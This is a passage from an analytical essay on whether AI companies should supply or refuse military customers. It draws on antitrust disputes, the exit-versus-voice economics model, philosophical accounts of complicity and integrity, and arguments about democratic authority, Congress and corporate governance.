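The companies' recent discussions about slowing AI development show how quickly such risks can become real. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) and Google on 18 September. They allege an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the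 alleged agreement could harm paid subscribers.

The complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, and uses no leaked documents. It cites Amodei's remark that a waiver would be necessary as evidence that the companies knew the risk. These are only allegations, but an executive who publicly offered to refuse a military contract if competitors did the same would be creating similar evidence. Altman took less legal risk in February when he told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, because a company is allowed to describe its own policy.

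The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

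Several of those experts wanted the government to offer guidance instead, for example through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. In 2024, the government withdrew its official guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The department's acting competition chief, Omeed Assefi, called for a replacement, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). He also warned AI companies against unlawful collaboration in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks existing law leaves the companies more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests.

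Companies that jointly refused to supply the military would be asking the Justice Department to approve a boycott of another federal department. Joint safety testing doesn't raise this problem. A law against the disputed uses would avoid it by requiring every supplier to refuse them, but the companies are considering refusal partly because Congress hasn't passed such a law.

### Exit and voice among investors

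In *Exit versus Voice*, the economists Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compare exit and voice for investors and consumers, using a formal model of firms that pollute. Each firm causes harm h, spread so widely that no single person notices it, and can avoid the harm by paying a fixed cost d. Society gains from the clean-up if h is greater than d. Socially responsible people give their own welfare full weight in their decisions and other people's welfare a weight λ, between 0 and 1. They care about consequences and would not shun a polluter merely to avoid being involved in the harm.

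In this theory, shareholders exercise voice by voting on whether the firm should clean up, and the vote is binding. If k shareholders own equal parts of the firm, cleaning up costs each of them d/k. A shareholder votes in favour if

λ × [h − (1 − 1/k) × d] > d/k.

The left side is the benefit to everyone else, minus what the other shareholders pay, multiplied by λ, the weight the voter gives it. As the number of shareholders grows, the voter's own cost shrinks towards zero, so anyone with a λ above zero votes in favour whenever h is greater than d. If most shareholders care about others even slightly, the vote therefore produces the best outcome for society.

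A real case shows the effect of spreading the cost. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont could have incinerated a toxic substance for about $19 million. Instead it released the substance into the Ohio River, at an estimated social cost of $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so incineration would have cost them $3.8 million, and they would have favoured it only if they gave other people's welfare at least about 1% as much weight as their own. (The calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family took part in the decision.) Incineration would have cost an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market about 19 cents.

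In the theory, exit does worse than voice. When responsible investors sell a polluter's shares, or responsible consumers boycott its products, the firm's value falls and some managers decide to clean up. But the lower price attracts selfish investors and customers, who partly undo the effect. People also have to care a good deal before they think taking part is worthwhile. Unless everybody is significantly responsible, exit cannot achieve the best outcome, and it can even push firms into clean-ups that cost more than the harm they prevent. Exit works better than voice if most investors are completely selfish, because they would vote against any clean-up. These results assume that people can see who has left and that those who leave can commit to staying away, and exit is weaker still if they can't.

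The finding about exit applies reasonably well to AI suppliers. A rival that takes over a refused contract acts like an investor who buys unwanted shares. But a large supplier's exit can have more effect than the theory suggests, because in the theory each investor is too small to affect prices, whereas the Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude.

The finding about voice applies much less well, because it depends on a binding vote. A supplier can advise or complain, but it has no vote on what its customer does. The nearest thing it can get is an enforceable contract term, and a contract that allows "any lawful use" removes most of that control. The supplier also bears the whole cost of losing the customer, so its position is closer to the Bronfmans' than to the small investor's. In the theory, all the investors know how large the harm is, whereas Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed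 about whether the restrictions prevented any harm.

The power to bind the American military belongs to Congress and, indirectly, to voters. The Pentagon makes a similar argument against letting suppliers set limits. So the theory gives some support to political action, but it doesn't show that a supplier should stay and argue. It applies most directly to the suppliers' shareholders, such as the 60 investors who asked Microsoft to review how it monitors misuse, though they made a request rather than cast a binding vote.

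### Staying to keep influence

Many people at AI companies believe that careful firms have to take part in a market to influence it. Amodei makes this argument for building advanced AI. If careful developers abstain, he writes, humanity loses the benefits or authoritarian powers end up with the technology. Anthropic therefore set out to build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that other companies would have to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The same reasoning can apply to a single customer. A company that keeps supplying the customer may learn how its product is used, warn against mistakes, and have a say when the customer writes new rules.

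Influence can be counted as part of s, the share of the harm that staying prevents. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.7, safeguards and influence together have to prevent at least 37% of the harm to justify staying. Suppose a company with no safeguards could prevent 60% of the harm by pressing the customer hard, but there is only an even chance that it would do so. Its influence then contributes 30% to s, which is less than 37%, so it should leave. If it would never press the customer, its influence contributes nothing.

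A company can always find a reason to wait. The next dispute may be more important, and using influence now could mean having none left for it. But by then the company may depend more on the customer's money, and the customer may have found other suppliers. Hirschman's point about credible threats applies here too, since a customer has little reason to listen to a supplier it knows will never leave.

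OpenAI used its influence to obtain two new sentences on surveillance within three days of signing, but it was in an unusually strong position. Google had a much longer relationship with the Pentagon and eight more weeks to negotiate, but it reportedly obtained no limit it could enforce.

Anthropic used its influence and lost the customer, which could support the case for keeping quiet, but it kept some influence over the government. Within two months, senior White House officials were discussing collaboration with Amodei, and agencies wanted access to Mythos. Anthropic's influence seems to have come mainly from having a model the government wanted, which didn't depend on its military contract. This supports Amodei's argument for staying among the leading developers, but not the claim that a company has to keep every customer to be heard.

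In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but objects to relying on the company that is currently winning. Karpf argues that the industry should not be trusted to police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. This objection matters for the influence argument because a company whose influence depends on commercial success will hesitate to use that influence in ways that threaten its success.

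Anthropic has made one commitment that does not depend on its rivals. It promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by early December Amodei had published a second essay with principles for legislation, and OpenAI also favoured pacing. These proposals are about how companies develop AI, but a supplier that stays in a military market to gain influence could make a similar commitment by publishing what would cause it to leave and reporting which terms it had managed to change. OpenAI has published part of this, including its red lines and the two revised sentences. Google has not published its classified contract, so outsiders can't tell what its influence achieved beyond the terms that reached the press.

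## Moral responsibility and the right to decide

Even if a rival would supply the same product for the same uses, a company might have a reason to refuse, because supplying it would mean taking part in something the company believes is wrong. The company might also have a reason to supply the product, if the decision belongs to an elected government.

### George and the laboratory

In *Utilitarianism for and against*, Williams (1973) describes George, a chemist who cannot find work after his doctorate. His health is poor, and the strain his wife's job puts on the family is harming their small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid post researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man says the laboratory will continue the work regardless, and that the next candidate has no scruples and would advance the research faster. Refusing would therefore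 increase the harm, because someone worse is certain to take the post.

Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, implies that George should take the job. Williams objects that this view makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. People build their lives around certain commitments, and George's opposition to these weapons may be one of them. Williams argues that it would be absurd to expect George to set it aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce the best overall outcome. He calls this demand an attack on George's integrity in the most literal sense, because it separates George's actions from his convictions.

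Williams thinks the utilitarian answer is wrong for George but probably right in his other example, so he doesn't claim that integrity settles every such case. In that example, Jim, a traveller, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams still asks Jim to take seriously the difference between killing someone and refusing when he knows that somebody else will kill.

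A military supplier that refuses surveillance work which a rival would do equally well is in a position close to George's. If its model would pick out fewer wrong buildings than the rival's, people may die because the company left, and its position is closer to Jim's. The comparison is loose because Jim can see the villagers, while the supplier can only guess who might be hurt.

It is also unclear whether a company can have integrity in this sense. Its managers change and can reverse its commitments, as Google's did when they repealed its pledge on weapons with a blog post. The nearest equivalent is probably a founding purpose like the one Anthropic described to the court. The argument is stronger for an individual engineer who will not work on a weapon than for a corporation.

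### Glover on making no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the older chemist's argument in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His examples include a weapons scientist and Britain's arms sales to South Africa. He points out that the same argument would excuse a hired killer, since somebody will always take the job. But Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he cannot dismiss the argument just because it has unpleasant implications.

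Glover first addresses the claim that one person's share of a harm can be too small to count. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. Each concludes that he has harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover infers that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it. If eight companies each supplied a small part of a harmful surveillance system, none could treat its share of the harm as zero.

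That reasoning doesn't cover a supplier whose rival would provide the identical part. For such cases, Glover looks at side effects. The scientist who turns down the weapons job could do useful research instead, whereas his replacement would probably not have chosen other work for its social value. Accepting the job also makes weapons research more respectable among colleagues who admire him, and refusing it lets him campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts but secretly works slowly, he has to deceive his employer every day, and the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life.

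These effects are small for an obscure chemist. Glover accepts that they may not outweigh the benefits of taking the job if the chemist has a large family and no other prospects, but he thinks that a refusal by someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A leading AI company is in Russell's position, since its competitors, customers and recruits notice what it does.

Glover also finds it unfair to stop pushing a car that others are pushing, because they then have to push harder. A supplier that accepts a contract when its rival has refused arguably does something similar, because the rival then faces any penalty alone. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on the paper, objects that unfairness might be wrong even when it adds to nobody's burden.

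Glover is least sympathetic to what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist: the lie may come into the world, but not through me. He replies that when one person refuses to take part in a wrong, other people usually suffer for it. We may admire Jim if he simply cannot bring himself to shoot, but we should admire him less if he cites Williams and refuses in order to preserve his integrity, when shooting would save nineteen lives.

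A company that leaves a market to protect its reputation, when it could reduce harm by staying, faces the serious objection that other people suffer for its refusal. This objection has no force when the outcome is the same either way, because the refusal then harms nobody else. A company that says its choice makes no difference has therefore given up the main moral argument for staying, and its remaining reason is financial.

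### Degrees of complicity

Companies take part in their customers' conduct to very different degrees. In a 2013 book, Chiara Lepora, who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin try to explain what makes one contribution to a wrong worse than another. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) summarises their account and defines complicity as contributing, or potentially contributing, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit the wrong together are co-principals, and each is fully responsible for it.

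The essay *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their assessment as a formula:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

- R is the contributor's responsibility. It depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew that the act was wrong.
- B is how bad the wrong is.
- C is the contribution, including how essential it was, how close it came to the harm and whether anyone could reverse it.
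- S is how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

These quantities have no established units, but the formula shows how they combine. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but R is zero, so the teller bears no blame. A willing contributor can be to blame even when S is zero, so a company that says it dislikes what the customer is doing may still be to blame.

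How easily a supplier can be replaced affects how much blame it bears for contributing to a wrong. A contribution is essential if the wrong would not have happened without it in any similar situation, and potentially essential if only some of the ways the wrong could have happened depended on it. A supplier with seven willing rivals makes a potentially essential contribution, which reduces its blame but does not remove it.

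Two of the essay's examples resemble choices that AI companies face. A researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm contributes to its later misuse but may not be to blame. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. Applied to AI suppliers, the distinctions look roughly like this:

| What the company supplies | Knowledge of the use | Contribution | Shared purpose |
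|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model on standard terms | Usually only that misuse is possible | Distant and easy to replace | Usually none |
| A model customised for the customer | The kind of work involved | Closer and harder to replace | Some, if the company designs for a harmful aim |
| Engineers on site | Often the particular project | Direct and continuing | High, if they help plan the harmful use |

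All this assumes the customer is doing something wrong. An engineer who helps the military shoot down missiles aimed at a city is not complicit in wrongdoing.

Claude Gov belongs in the middle row, and OpenAI's security-cleared engineers may belong in the last row. OpenAI presents these engineers as a safeguard, but an engineer who notices misuse and carries on knows more than a distant supplier could, and is therefore more responsible. Monitoring increases a company's responsibility unless the company acts on what it learns.

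Lepora and Goodin also blame people who should have known, so a company can't avoid blame by choosing not to investigate. A company that cannot see into a classified network has a better excuse than one that could investigate its own data centre and decides not to. The government's threats also made acceptance somewhat less voluntary for the companies that signed after Anthropic's refusal, though none of them was in the bank teller's position.

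A red line can leave out much of what a company contributes to harm. Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) describes a brief that four organisations filed in the California case in support of neither side. The organisations argued that Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons fails to address the danger that semi-autonomous AI poses to civilians. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a model that proposes an unlawful target contributes to the attack even if an officer approves the target, though the officer's decision makes the contribution less direct.

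Lepora and Goodin wrote about humanitarian work, where an agency may have to supply a warlord to reach starving people. They think this can be the lesser evil and still contribute to wrongdoing, and that the agency should acknowledge both. A supplier that stays in a military market to reduce harm can honestly take the same position, provided its presence does reduce harm.

### The claim of elected governments

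A company may be right that a use is unsafe and still lack the right to decide whether it goes ahead. *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* quotes a post in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces. Semafor's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* reports the Pentagon's position that the military should decide how to use AI models, as it does with any weapon it buys.

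The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. AFPI argued that decisions about fighting wars must stay with constitutionally accountable officials, according to *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026). In its view, a company that sells to the military and markets itself as indispensable cannot decide when the country may use its technology. After the California ruling, Thayer conceded that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a company that benefits from being embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

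In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, who argued that applying limits that sound simple involves difficult decisions. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, somebody has to decide whether that includes protecting a ship during an attack, or a carrier group that another country considers a threat. A supplier that can enforce the limit gets a say in those decisions. Luckey sells weapons to the Pentagon and has an interest in the outcome, but he is right that somebody has to interpret such terms.

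Thompson asked what standard should be used to decide which uses to allow, if not laws passed by an elected Congress. He also made what he called a more brutal argument. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argued that if AI matters that much, no government will let a private company keep the final say over it. He said the government would destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepted a subordinate position.

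Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for more government oversight of AI, replied that this may predict how powerful states behave but doesn't justify it. He also doubted that it explained the Pentagon's conduct. A government afraid of private companies with the equivalent of nuclear weapons would worry about the whole industry, but this one punished a single supplier and signed contracts with its rivals.

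The argument from democracy supports Congress more clearly than Hegseth. The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, but it gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. Hegseth's post named the president and the people but not Congress. The writer John Gruber (2026) read Thompson's column as a case against rule by corporations, but he also thought Congress was the body missing from the dispute. "Any lawful use" came from a secretary's memo, and Congress had not voted on it.

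### Declining to sell and controlling the use

Even AFPI accepts that a company may decline to sell. Wiblin goes further, arguing that democracy depends on people being free to refuse work they oppose. How much control a supplier may keep after a sale is a harder question.

The democratic objection is weak against a company that refuses to sell, because the government can still buy elsewhere or build its own system. If both sides sign a contract with a clear restriction, the government has agreed to the limit and can plan around it. The objection is strong when a company must approve individual operations, because the company then shares the commander's decision. A company that can switch off a system during an operation shares that decision too.

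Anthropic's limits were in between. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's contract did not allow it to cut the military off suddenly, but officers could not be sure how the company would interpret its ban on mass surveillance in a future dispute. AFPI argued that such uncertainty is an operational risk even if nobody intends sabotage.

That is a fair reason to ask for precise definitions, a long notice period and a second supplier. It may also be a reason to end the contract, as Wiblin accepts. But it doesn't show that a supplier must give up every limit, because the Pentagon accepted these two limits when it signed in 2025.

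### Gaps in the law and the maker's knowledge

In January, Hegseth defined responsible AI as truthful AI that the military uses securely and within the law, according to Hendrix. Under this definition, a lawful use needs no further ethical test. Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), fourteen scholars who supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, rejected that view, arguing that a lawful use can still be wrong.

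The gap between law and ethics is probably widest for surveillance. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, told the same court that the Pentagon and other agencies collect data very broadly, and that AI makes this more dangerous. Thompson shares some of their concern, and thinks many supposed protections against surveillance came from the effort it used to take, which AI removes. But he wants new laws and stronger oversight, and thinks relying on an unelected executive would lead to something worse.

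But somebody has to decide before those laws exist. If a supplier refuses, Congress can still authorise the surveillance later, but nobody can undo surveillance that has already happened. Surveillance also differs from most military decisions because its subjects include the voters who are supposed to hold the government to account. If journalists and opposition parties cannot organise without the government watching, winning an election gives the government less authority to watch them.

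Wiblin adds that the public seems to side with Anthropic. In a YouGov/Economist poll, Americans were nearly twice as likely to support letting AI companies restrict military use of their tools as to say the military should be free to use them however it wants. This result weakens the claim that such limits defy the public, but respondents were not choosing Amodei's particular limits.

A developer's knowledge of its model gives it a different kind of reason to refuse a use. Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists agree with Anthropic that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons. They contrast autonomous targeting with driverless cars, for which the developer Waymo has set itself a standard of "demonstrably safe AI". A developer has seen its model fail in ways a customer may not have, and can reasonably refuse to sell it for a task it expects the model to fail.

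However, expertise does not obviously give the maker the right to make the final decision. An aircraft manufacturer tells an air force the speed at which the wings may break, and the air force decides whether a mission justifies flying near that speed. The military also knows things about combat that Anthropic does not.

The theologians would object to autonomous weapons even if the models improved. Catholic teaching on just war requires a human to judge whether the force is proportionate and whether it spares civilians. The theologians think this judgment takes practical wisdom and not "mere pattern matching", so no autonomous weapon could meet the requirement. Their position is stricter than Anthropic's. If they are right, a safety test could not settle whether such weapons are acceptable, which is a reason to settle it by public debate and law.

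### Congress, purchasing rules and treaties

Congress could set limits that bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself, but so far it has mostly asked for information. Toh told Hendrix that the last annual defence policy legislation before the dispute requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives its safeguards for developing autonomous weapons, and to explain why and for how long. Toh called this the bare minimum. He wants Congress to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon's directive leaves undefined.

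Congress has passed no law against either of the uses that Anthropic refused. In 2026, the bipartisan Senate bill on AI contractors proposed only reporting requirements and voluntary guidance, and the president's June order left the rules on autonomous weapons to the Pentagon. Individual members have objected by letter, and Congress can hold hearings, but these can only expose a practice, not stop it. Whitesides (2026), a member of the House, wrote to Hegseth on the day of the deadline that his ultimatum risked sidestepping congressional oversight. Toh pointed out that Congress can also act without a new law by asking how the military used AI in Venezuela and Iran.

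Government purchasing rules are quicker to write than statutes, and they could keep suppliers from competing to offer the weakest limits. But the executive can rewrite them just as quickly, and the Pentagon used its own rules to demand fewer limits. Rosen argues that contracts cannot replace proper governance, and notes that OpenAI negotiated its safeguards hastily, privately and without congressional oversight.

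A treaty could also bind America's rivals, which would answer the objection that restraint helps China. The Vatican has called for a worldwide moratorium on autonomous weapons, and in 2023 Pope Francis called for a treaty on AI. Thompson doubts that international law means much without someone to enforce it. Enforcing limits on autonomous weapons would be especially difficult, because a drone that requires human approval may need only a software change to operate without it.

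A treaty or an international standard could also protect people whom American law largely does not. Neither Anthropic's limits nor OpenAI's prohibit the mass surveillance of foreigners, which Rosen notes has long worried US allies. Foreigners do not vote in American elections, so the argument from democratic authority gives them little reason to accept the result.

None of these bodies is likely to act soon. The facial recognition companies have been waiting for Congress since 2020. Until a public body sets a limit, refusing is a defensible stopgap, and it is more democratically legitimate if the company says publicly what law would replace it. Duffy hoped that companies opposed to mass surveillance would support much stronger privacy laws, and noted that such laws would also restrict how those companies build their own products.

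### What a company owes its staff and shareholders

Lepora and Goodin's distinctions apply to employees personally, because employees do the work. In one of the essay's examples, an engineer helps build an oppressive system because her employer threatens to fire her. She is complicit, though the threat reduces her blame. A company that lets staff decline such work spares them from having to choose between complicity and losing their jobs.

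Staff also need to know what they are working on. Telling them is difficult on classified projects, but Google could at least have told its AI researchers that it was signing a contract, instead of letting them learn of it from the press. Employees who joined because of a published pledge have a reasonable claim to be told before the company drops it.

Their claim to decide company policy is weaker. Google's engineers are also unelected, and the roughly 600 who signed the letter did not represent all their colleagues, some of whom presumably want to work on defence. An individual's refusal to do the work doesn't raise this problem, because the company can still assign someone else.

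Shareholders can object that managers are giving up revenue to satisfy their own consciences. American courts generally defer to directors who can give a plausible business reason, and there are usually several for refusing work, such as recruitment, reputation and legal risk. Google and IBM are ordinary companies, and both gave up work. Investors may also want more restraint, as the 60 Microsoft shareholders did.

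Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This gives directors a clearer defence if they turn down a profitable contract, but does not oblige them to do so. Only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue over how directors strike this balance, so someone whose data a customer analyses cannot use this law to challenge the decision.

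OpenAI's main business is also a public benefit corporation, and it signed. Its directors could argue that equipping a democratic country's armed forces benefits the public, and Anthropic's could argue the same about refusing two uses. The legal form gives both companies more room to act on their judgement, but who controls the board probably matters more.
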